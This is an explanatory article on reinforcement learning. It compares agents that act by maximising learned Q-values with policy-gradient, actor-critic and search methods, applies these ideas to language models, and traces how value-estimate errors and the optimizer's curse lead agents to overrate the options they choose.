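# Acting by maximising a learned value function, and what happens to the function's errors

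## What does it mean to act by maximising a learned value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical signal, the reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games, Go and Dota 2, and AI companies now use it as a late stage in training large language models. Some trained agents use a learned estimate of how well each available action will turn out, and take the action with the highest estimate. Others follow a learned rule that produces actions directly, and any evaluation of those actions happened during training. The difference matters because learned estimates contain errors, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate tends to choose one it overrates.

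### Values and the greedy rule

An agent meets its environment as a series of states. In each state it takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward that follows from a given time on, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

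$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Returns vary from run to run, and value functions give their average. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return when an agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

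Murphy (2024) gives a small example in *Reinforcement Learning*. Three squares stand in a column with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and only the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1. If the agent plays optimally and $\gamma$ is 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top one. Moving up from the middle square is still worth 0.73, because the agent can turn round. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the move out of the bottom exit has any value. If $\gamma$ is 1, every move is worth 1 except leaving by the top exit, so the agent can no longer use the values to choose a direction from the middle square.

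These numbers fit together in a way that makes them learnable. Write $Q^*$ for the values under the best possible policy, $R(s,a)$ for the immediate reward and $s'$ for the next state. The Bellman optimality equation is then

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. Moving down from the middle square has a value of $0 + 0.9 \times \max(0.81, 1) = 0.9$.

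Q-learning turns the equation into an update. After each step the agent moves its old estimate some fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a new target:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

The target, in square brackets, contains another of the agent's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. In Murphy's run of the example, all estimates start at zero and $\eta$ is 1. After the first episode, only the last move has a nonzero estimate, which is 1. The second episode gives the middle square a value of 0.9, and the third gives the top square 0.81. Because the target uses the best next action, regardless of which action the agent took next, Q-learning can use data from old versions of the agent or from the logs of a different system. With one table entry per state and action, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ if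 the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\eta$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The deep Q-networks that made the method famous on Atari games replaced the table with a neural network, which removed that guarantee.

To act, the agent applies the greedy rule:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

The agent has no separately stored policy and works out its choice from Q each time. V alone would not be enough, because the agent would also have to predict which state each action leads to. The values in Q already account for where each action leads. During training, the agent usually tries some actions that don't have the highest Q-value, for instance by acting at random with a small probability $\epsilon$, since otherwise it might never discover that it has underestimated an action's value.

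### Training the policy directly

Policy gradient methods skip the argmax. A network with parameters $\theta$ takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts $\theta$ so as to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$. The gradient, which is the direction of steepest improvement, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

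The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points towards parameters that make the action taken more likely, and the return scales the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the derivation. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$, so the other terms have zero gradient. The agent can therefore improve without modelling its environment or comparing the available actions.

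REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, samples some runs and plugs the observed returns into the formula. The resulting gradient estimate is noisy, so implementations usually subtract a baseline, roughly the return expected from the current state. Better-than-expected results then raise an action's probability, and worse-than-expected results lower it. Any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the common modern form, takes several update steps on each batch of sampled behaviour and limits how far they can change the policy. Once a successful action has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the agent sampled it, the objective goes flat and gives no further incentive to raise the action's probability.

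A policy gradient agent acts by drawing from the probabilities its network outputs, without maximising anything at that moment. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that the return in REINFORCE is a sampled estimate of Q. On their account, the agent still needs values to learn, though not to act, and discards them after each episode. A Q-learning agent instead keeps its values and derives a temporary policy from them whenever it needs one.

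### One state, three actions

Suppose a trained network outputs the numbers 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5 for actions A, B and C in a single state. The agent's behaviour depends on how it uses these numbers.

One option besides argmax is a softmax, which turns the numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours the highest-valued action. The softmax behaves like argmax when $\tau$ is near zero and approaches a uniform random choice when $\tau$ is high. A policy network uses the same formula, normally with $\tau$ set to 1, to convert its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities.

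| Action | Learned number | As Q, argmax | As Q, softmax with τ = 1 | As Q, softmax with τ = 0.1 | As logits of a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| B | 1.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 | less than 0.001 | 0.11 |

The logits column matches the column for $\tau = 1$, so an observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell the two agents apart. But the numbers mean different things. As a Q-estimate, the 2.0 for A is a prediction of the return, which experience can prove wrong, while as a logit it predicts nothing. Adding 100 to all three numbers would make the Q-estimates badly wrong but leave the trained policy unchanged. Nor does using an argmax show that an agent is maximising value. A policy network that always takes its top logit is picking its most probable action, which may not have the highest expected return.

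The difference appears after a single update. Suppose the agent tries B, the episode ends, and the return is 3. With $\eta = 0.5$, Q-learning raises its estimate for B from 1.8 to 2.4 and leaves those for A and C unchanged. B now has the highest estimate, so the greedy agent, which never chose B outside exploration, now always chooses it. A policy gradient step with the same step size and a baseline of 2 uses an advantage of 1. It raises B's logit by 0.5 times one minus B's probability, and lowers each of the other logits by 0.5 times that action's probability. B's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.53.

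Murphy illustrates the same sensitivity with two actions rated 4.9 and 5.1. A softmax at temperature 1 chooses them 45% and 55% of the time, while an agent that is greedy nine times in ten and random otherwise chooses them 5% and 95% of the time. If the ratings drift to 5.05 and 4.95, the softmax probabilities barely change, but the nearly greedy agent's split reverses to 95% and 5%.

For softmax agents, the two families of methods are closely related. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) shows that if the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, "soft" Q-learning, which uses a smoothed maximum, is exactly equivalent to a policy gradient method. The paper suggests that Q-learning may have been carrying out policy gradient updates, which would partly explain why it often works well even though its value estimates are very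 inaccurate. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the remaining difference between the two gradients to the constant that can be added to every action's number without changing the policy. The exact result covers only the smoothed maximum, not a hard argmax, although the smoothed update comes to resemble the hard one as rewards grow large.

### Actor-critic methods and search

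Actor-critic methods sit between the two families because they learn both a policy, the actor, and a value function, the critic. PPO usually uses the critic as a baseline during training and doesn't use it when the agent acts. Other designs, such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), rely on the critic much more. DDPG suits continuous actions such as motor torques, where there is no short list of options to take a maximum over. It trains the actor to output whatever action the critic rates highest, so the maximisation happens during training rather than when the agent acts. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 guide to types of reinforcement learning algorithm, places DDPG on a spectrum between policy optimisation and Q-learning, along with soft actor-critic, which uses random policies and adds a bonus for randomness.

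None of these agents looks ahead when it acts. A greedy Q-learning agent runs its network on the current state, gets one value per action and takes the action with the highest value. Those values already include what the agent has learned about future rewards.

Tree search looks ahead by using a model of the environment, such as the rules of chess, to generate the states that could follow each action, then the states that could follow those. If the search stops before reaching a final state, a learned value function scores the states at the edge of the tree, called leaves, and the search passes those scores back to the starting point. In the three-action example, suppose the agent can reach leaves worth 1.2 or 0.9 through A, 1.9 or 0.4 through B, and 0.5 or 0.3 through C. With no rewards on the way and no discounting, the search chooses B, whose best leaf is worth 1.9, although greedy choice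 over the original numbers would have chosen A. Model-predictive control, common in robotics, is a related method. The agent plans over a fixed window, carries out only the first action and then plans again, and a learned value function can estimate the rewards beyond the window.

Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of finding an answer. Direct optimisation assesses the options afresh in each situation, and tree search is the standard case. Amortised optimisation fits a function from situations to answers during training and afterwards just evaluates it, so every later use draws on the same training computation. In Millidge's chess example, a search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time, while an amortised player would have to see millions of games. The amortised player's move in an unfamiliar position depends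 on how well its learned function generalises. Given enough computing time, a direct optimiser can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before.

Millidge puts Q-learning on the amortised side, together with policy gradients. That may look odd for a method whose agent takes a maximum at every step, but it seems right. The maximisation runs over a handful of finished numbers, and giving the agent more time to choose would not change its choice, whereas more time lets a tree search go deeper. "Maximises a learned value" and "optimises directly" are therefore different descriptions, and a greedy Q-learning agent fits only the first of them. (Whether either one makes an agent more goal-directed is a matter of dispute.)

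Real systems mostly mix the two kinds. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a learned policy suggests which moves to search, and a learned value function estimates how good a position is so that the search doesn't have to play every line out to the end. Its successor AlphaZero also uses search to improve the policy. The search finds a better move than the policy would have picked alone, and training then shifts the policy towards that move. According to Millidge, people seem to do something similar, acting out of habit on familiar tasks and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy for it.

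### The same vocabulary for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current state with that token added. The reward is zero until the model produces the token that ends its answer, when it receives the score for the whole answer. Rewards are normally not discounted. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it is a policy in the ordinary sense. The *base model* is the policy that proposes text before scoring.

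An action can also be larger than a token. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) groups tokens into reasoning steps and treats each step as one action. This grouping doesn't change the probability of any given text. Much work on training from human preferences treats the entire answer as a single action, and *From r to Q* (2024) compares that view with the token-by-token one.

A learned score has to predict different things depending on how much of an answer counts as one action. If the whole answer is one action, nothing comes after it, so its Q-value is its expected reward. A reward model, which scores finished answers and usually learns from human preferences, can then serve as the Q-function over answers. A developer who samples sixteen answers and keeps the one with the highest score is applying the greedy rule to those sixteen.

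Partial answers are harder, because the score has to cover text that does not exist yet. Lambert separates several kinds of model that people easily confuse:

- An outcome verifier estimates, at each token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that probability is V for whichever model wrote the training answers.
- A value function trained alongside a policy predicts the reward still to come under that policy, and its targets shift as the policy changes. The outcome verifier learns from a fixed set of labels.
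- A process reward model scores each reasoning step, typically for whether the step is correct. That is not quite a value, since a correct step can lead nowhere useful. Some developers get their labels by sampling many continuations from each step and counting how many succeed, and the resulting scores come much closer to V.

Unlike actions in most environments, adding a token to a text has a perfectly predictable result, so the Q-value of a token is the V of the text with that token appended. An agent with only a V-type score normally needs a separate model of its environment to choose an action. For text, that model is simply concatenation, so any score for partial answers can be used to rank possible next steps or evaluate the leaves of a search.

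Some work treats a language model's own logits as Q-values. If an agent earns a bonus for randomness with weight $\beta$, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, which is the softmax again with $\beta$ as its temperature. *Direct Value Optimization* includes a proof, following earlier work, that a language model's logits always form an optimal Q-function of this soft kind under some reward. *ShiQ* (2025) trains the logits as Q-values, with a loss built from a Bellman equation. The proof alone shows only that a suitable reward exists for any set of logits, not that a given model has learned to predict returns anyone cares about.

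Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients. One reason, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that these methods directly optimise policies that choose at random, and language models normally produce text by sampling. PPO needs another large language model to serve as the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative for training models to reason, drops the critic and instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, using their average score as the baseline. After training with either method, the model answers users by sampling from its policy, without a critic or a reward model. It maximises a learned value only if a developer adds a score at that stage, either to choose among finished answers or to steer the text as the model writes it.

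## How do a critic's errors enter each kind of learning?

An agent with a learned value function can credit an action with results that never followed it in any recorded run. A wrong estimate in one state can also distort choices in another. How far the error spreads depends on how the algorithm uses its critic, which varies a good deal among methods called "policy gradient".

### Three recorded runs

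Take an environment in which the agent earns a reward only on reaching $s_3$, $s_4$ or $s_5$, where the episode ends. There is no discounting, and the agent has three runs to learn from:

- $s_2 \to s_3$, with a return of 10
- $s_1 \to s_4$, with a return of 5
- $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_5$, with a return of 0

Q-learning replays these runs until its estimates settle. Moving from $s_2$ to $s_3$ gets a value of 10, moving from $s_2$ to $s_5$ gets 0, and moving from $s_1$ to $s_4$ gets 5. The remaining move earns nothing itself, so its value comes from the best move available afterwards:

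$$Q(s_1, \text{to } s_2) = 0 + \max(10, 0) = 10$$

A greedy agent that starts in $s_1$ therefore goes to $s_2$ and then to $s_3$, a path that no recorded run followed. Q-learning has joined the start of one run to the end of another.

REINFORCE weights each action by the return that followed it. From $s_1$, moving to $s_4$ brought 5 and moving to $s_2$ brought 0, so the update favours $s_4$. In $s_2$ the update favours $s_3$, so the agent learns what to do in $s_2$ while also learning to avoid it. New runs would soon correct this. If the policy began by choosing at random, moving to $s_2$ was worth 5 on average, the same as moving to $s_4$. Once the update has made $s_3$ the more likely choice in $s_2$, moving to $s_2$ is worth more than 5, but the agent has to sample that move again to find out.

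Q-learning can join runs only where they share a state, and every step of the new path has to appear somewhere in the data. If no run had gone from $s_1$ to $s_2$, a table would still hold its starting value for that move, and a neural network's estimate would be based only on other moves.

### When the estimate for $s_3$ is wrong

Now suppose that the 10 was a fluke and that reaching $s_3$ is really worth 2. The best choice from $s_1$ is then $s_4$, which gives a return of 5. Q-learning overrates the move from $s_2$ to $s_3$ by 8, and because it takes the maximum, it also overrates the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ by 8. The agent therefore chooses $s_2$ and gets a return of only 2.

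REINFORCE does better on the same three runs. It also trains on the inflated 10, but $s_3$ is still the right choice in $s_2$, and no run from $s_1$ reached $s_3$, so the 10 doesn't affect the choice in $s_1$. This is partly luck, because if the 10 had come at the end of a run from $s_1$, REINFORCE would have made every move in that run more likely.

An agent that can act will discover the mistake. Suppose it starts each episode in $s_1$, chooses actions greedily, receives a reward of 2 every time it reaches $s_3$, and moves its estimates halfway to each new target.

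| Episodes completed | Estimate for $s_2 \to s_3$ | Estimate for $s_1 \to s_2$ | Next choice in $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | $s_2$ |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | $s_2$ |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | $s_2$ |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | $s_2$ |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | $s_4$ |

The mistake lowers the agent's return by 3 in each of four episodes, and then the agent switches to $s_4$. An agent that chooses the actions it overrates collects data showing that they are overrated, a process *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls corrective feedback. The correction stops once the error no longer affects the agent's choice. The estimate for moving to $s_2$ stays at 4.5, more than twice the true value, but does no harm there. Corrective feedback doesn't fix underestimates, which is why agents also explore.

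The second row of the table shows how a wrong target can delay learning. The agent updated its estimate for the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ in the first episode, but the estimate stayed at 10 because the target was itself a wrong estimate. Kumar and colleagues argue that the problem can be much worse than a short delay. In their example, seven states form a tree, with rewards only at the leaves. Every run starts at the root, so the agent visits the root often and any one leaf rarely, even though the errors begin at the leaves. Their approximator also treats some states as similar, so an update at a frequently visited state can spoil a correct estimate elsewhere. They prove that in a family of environments like this, Q-learning on the agent's own data can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even when the approximator could represent the right values almost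 perfectly.

They also ran experiments in small environments where they knew the true values. The value error rose for long stretches of training even when they gave the algorithm every possible transition, so poor exploration could not explain the rise. When they trained on true rewards in a one-step problem instead, the error fell until the estimates had converged. Trying an overrated action therefore corrects its value reliably when the agent learns from observed rewards, but less reliably when it learns from its own estimates.

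### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on recorded data. It can replay its record of the move to $s_3$ a million times, and the reward will be 10 each time. If the data held many separate records of that move, their average reward would be close to 2. The danger therefore lies in actions with few or no records in the data. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), online learning can be unsafe because the agent explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because the agent can't check its extrapolations.

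A neural network outputs a value for any action, including actions missing from the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how these values enter training. The target for an action contains $Q(s', a')$, where $s'$ is the next state in the data and $a'$ is the action the current policy would take there, which may not appear in the data. Training also pushes the policy towards actions with high Q-values, so if the network greatly overestimates an unseen action, the policy learns to choose it and the inflated value enters the next round of targets. This happens whether the policy is a separate actor or the greedy rule.

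One experiment in that survey trained soft actor-critic on fixed data from a simulated running task. The return improved early in training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets generally didn't prevent the fall, which suggests that ordinary overfitting wasn't the cause.

Some fixed datasets cause much less trouble. QT-Opt, a Q-learning system for robots, learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably. Standard actor-critic methods can also do very well on data from a policy that acted uniformly at random, because such data covers the full range of actions. According to *SMAC* (2026), most methods for other data keep the policy close to the recorded actions, restrict which actions can enter the targets, or lower the values of unseen actions.

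Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent's learning depends on choosing its own actions. They trained pairs of Q-networks on Atari games. Both networks had the same architecture and received the same batches of data in the same order, but only the "active" one chose the actions that produced the data. The passive network generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training.

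A further test is evidence against overestimated targets as the cause. When the passive network received the active network's targets, it stopped overestimating relative to its partner, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. In another test, a copy of a trained agent learned from data that the frozen original kept generating. The copy played well at first, but its performance then collapsed, even when it learned only from observed returns, without bootstrapping.

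Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. They argue that the network extrapolates badly to actions that are rare in the data, and that even slightly overestimating the value of such an action can lead a greedy agent to choose it wrongly. The three-run example, which has no neural network, overstates the role bootstrapping played in these experiments. The gap narrowed substantially when the passive agent generated 10–20% of its training data itself, and closed when it generated half.

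### A critic used only as a baseline

A policy gradient agent can have a badly wrong critic and still follow the right gradient on average, provided that it uses the critic only as a baseline. The update then weights $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ by the return minus $b(s)$, where $b(s)$ is the critic's estimate for the state. The baseline's average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

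The probabilities add up to 1, so no change to the parameters can raise or lower them all at once. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the policy chose B with probability 0.40. When the agent samples B, the baseline term for B's logit is $0.6\,b$, and when it samples another action, the term is $-0.4\,b$. The average is $0.4 \times 0.6\,b - 0.6 \times 0.4\,b = 0$ for any value of $b$.

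A bad baseline still adds noise. Suppose B brings a return of 3 and the baseline is 100 when it should be 2. The advantage is then −97, so the update makes B much less likely even though B did well. Updates after A and C do the same to those actions. Over enough samples the errors cancel, so they cannot favour one action on average. But batches are finite, and a few large errors can damage a policy.

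The proof requires that the agent draws its actions from the policy it is updating and that the baseline doesn't depend on the action drawn. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the baseline may depend on anything that came before the action. The paper's algorithm updates the policy with the old critic and uses the new one only in the next round. Refitting the critic on the same batch first would give it information about how the sampled actions turned out. If the critic then fit the batch perfectly, every advantage would be zero and the policy wouldn't change.

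### Where bias enters a policy gradient

Most actor-critic methods ask more of the critic than this, because full returns are noisy. They replace part of the observed return with the critic's estimate of the rewards still to come. Generalised advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, controls how much they replace. It starts from the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

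and adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The critic appears twice in $\delta_t$. The term $-V(s_t)$ is a baseline, and errors in it average out. The term $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ stands in for future rewards and depends on the action, because the action affects the next state. If $\lambda$ is 1, the later $\delta$ terms cancel $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ and leave the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic adds no bias however wrong it is. If $\lambda$ is below 1, part of the error in $V(s_{t+1})$ stays in the gradient.

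The three runs show how much. For the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ in the run that ended at $s_5$, the formula gives

$$\hat{A} = (1-\lambda)\,V(s_2) - V(s_1)$$

A critic that averages the two recorded returns from $s_2$ sets $V(s_2)$ to 5. The agent then credits the move with 0 when $\lambda = 1$, as REINFORCE does, and with 5 when $\lambda = 0$, the same as for $s_4$. But if the reward at $s_3$ is really 2, a policy that chooses at random in $s_2$ gets an average return of only 1, so the critic's estimate is 4 too high. This error adds 4 to the advantage when $\lambda$ is 0, 0.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.95 and nothing when $\lambda$ is 1.

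In simulated two-legged walking, Schulman and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, which reduces the bias without removing all of it. They found the bias at $\lambda = 0$ "prohibitively large". They consider bias more harmful than noise because more samples reduce noise, while a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

The critic in these methods scores only states that the agent has reached. The update never searches the available actions for the one the critic rates highest, so no step picks out the critic's largest overestimates. A biased critic can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

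GRPO has no critic, so it has no critic errors. Its baseline is the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four score the same, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt about which answers are better.

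The group average includes the answer under evaluation, so it isn't quite the kind of baseline used in the proof. With $G$ independent answers, subtracting it multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, which leaves the direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the group's size and the variety of its scores, and that earlier work found a bias in GRPO's objective that can favour longer answers. Lambert says developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. If the scores come from a reward model, that model's errors still reach the policy.

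### Actors that climb the critic

DDPG uses its critic very differently. Its actor, with parameters $\phi$, outputs a single action $\pi_\phi(s)$, and training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\right]$$

The first factor is the slope of Q with respect to the action. It gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise Q fastest, and the second factor converts that into a change in the actor's parameters. The formula is correct for the true Q, but in practice the agent has only the critic's estimate, and no observed return appears in the actor's update.

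Suppose that in some state the true return from applying a motor torque $a$ is $1 - a^2$, so the best torque is 0. The critic has learned $1 - a^2 + 0.6a$. The actor follows the critic's slope, $0.6 - 2a$, up to a torque of 0.3, where the critic predicts a return of 1.09 but the true return is 0.91. If the critic were instead 100 too high for every torque, its slope would be correct and the actor would still choose 0. As with a baseline, an error that is the same for all actions doesn't affect the choice in that state, but one that varies with the action moves the actor towards actions that the critic overrates.

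Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that such training leads to overestimation under fairly mild conditions. They compare two small updates of the same policy, the first following the gradient of the learned critic and the second following the gradient of the true value function. The critic's estimate for the first updated policy is at least as high as for the second, but the first policy's true value is no higher. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy's value on average, it must overestimate the first's, or at best get it exactly right. Each update may add only a little overestimation, but an overestimated action becomes part of the policy, and the critic's next targets then depend on it.

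"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" compared DDPG's value estimates with the returns its policy actually earned on two simulated movement tasks, and found clear overestimation. The paper's algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the training targets. This can produce underestimates, which the paper considers much less harmful because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error.

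Despite its name, DDPG has more in common with Q-learning here than with REINFORCE. In *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024) point out that DDPG trains its critic on Q-learning's target, but replaces $\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ with $Q(s', \pi_\phi(s'))$. They also built a Q-learning method that approximates the maximum by scoring sampled actions, and it was competitive with DDPG on control tasks with up to 21 action dimensions. For tracing a critic's errors, whether training searches for actions with high estimated values matters more than whether the method is a policy gradient method.

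### When the two families coincide

Where the equivalence between soft Q-learning and policy gradient methods holds, a critic's errors affect both in the same way. In their 2017 proof of it, Schulman and colleagues begin with a single decision. The agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\bar\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r] - \tau D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi]$$

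$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty amounts to a bonus for random choice. The best policy is a softmax of the rewards, weighted by $\bar\pi$, so the agent learns estimates $q(a)$ and acts on a softmax of those. Each estimate then splits into a part for the state and a part for the policy:

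$$q(a) = v + \tau \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

Here $v$ is the smoothed maximum of the estimates. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(q(a) - r)^2$. Substituting the split form into the gradient of that error gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\tau\, \nabla_\theta \left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r] - \tau D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi]\right) + \nabla_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(v - \hat v)^2\right]$$

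where $\hat v$ is the observed reward minus the penalty, held fixed. Reducing the Q-learning error therefore raises the penalised reward, as a policy gradient does, and also fits a state value. The paper extends the proof to sequences of decisions. The matching policy gradient method is then an actor-critic one whose advantages contain bootstrapped values. The result doesn't make REINFORCE equivalent to Q-learning on the three recorded runs.

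The proof requires the penalty, the softmax policy, and actions sampled from that policy. It also requires value fitting to have a weight of $1/\tau$ relative to the policy gradient. The two gradients are then equal in expectation, though they can differ on individual samples. With the usual $\tau$ of 0.01, the weight is 100, compared with about 0.5 in a standard actor-critic method. The higher weight made both methods unstable on Atari. After Schulman and colleagues rescaled the Q-learning gradient to the usual weight, the two methods had almost identical learning curves in most of the games tested.

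*A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) describes standard Q-learning, with its hard maximum, as the limit in which the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero and the bonus for randomness disappears. The policy gradient part of the formula is multiplied by $\tau$, so it vanishes in this limit and the equivalence no longer holds. A small $\tau$ may still behave much like a hard maximum in practice. When Schulman and colleagues replaced the hard maximum in a deep Q-network with a smoothed one, the version with a randomness bonus did slightly better on Atari. A version with a KL penalty did worse, although the two differ only by a constant reward that encourages longer episodes.

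The equivalence between soft Q-learning and policy gradients also fails on old data, because its derivation averages over actions from the current policy. One-step soft Q-learning can still use such data, as ordinary Q-learning can, but the matching policy gradient would need a correction for the difference between the old and current policies. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a related property that still holds on old data. With a randomness bonus, the optimal values and the optimal policy's probabilities satisfy a consistency equation along any sequence of actions, whichever policy produced it. Their algorithm learns by reducing violations of that equation, so it can use both old and new data.

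The gradient result holds for any network that outputs Q-values, as long as the policy and the state value both come from those outputs. But it only compares updates, so it doesn't guarantee that training ends with accurate values. In *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016) studied the policy that policy gradient training converges to when it includes a bonus for randomness. With a separate table entry for every state and action, this policy is exactly a softmax of its own advantages, so its probabilities rank the actions by expected return. With a neural network this is unlikely to hold exactly, and how closely it holds depends on how well the network can represent the policy.

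## Why is the option with the highest estimate usually overrated?

Even when estimates are right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option can come out on top by being good, by having an estimate that happens to be too high, or both. In the example with three recorded runs, one lucky reward misled the agent in this way. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in the context of decision analysis, where a company might rank projects by estimated profit, but the argument applies to anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate, including an agent that follows the greedy rule.

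### The size of the effect

Suppose option $i$ is really worth $\mu_i$ and the agent has an unbiased estimate $v_i$, so that $\mathbb{E}[v_i] = \mu_i$. The agent chooses option $k$, which has the highest estimate. That estimate is never lower than the estimate for any particular option, so its average can't be lower than any $\mu_i$, including the best one. No choice is worth more than the best option, so

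$$\mathbb{E}[v_k] = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i v_i\right] \ge \max_i \mu_i \ge \mathbb{E}[\mu_k]$$

On average, then, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, unless one best option gets the highest estimate every time. This holds even if the errors aren't normal, independent or equally large.

The effect is easiest to calculate when $n$ options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent then overrates its choice, on average, by $\sigma$ times the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For large $n$, this is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$.

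| Number of options | Expected maximum error, in units of σ | Approximation √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

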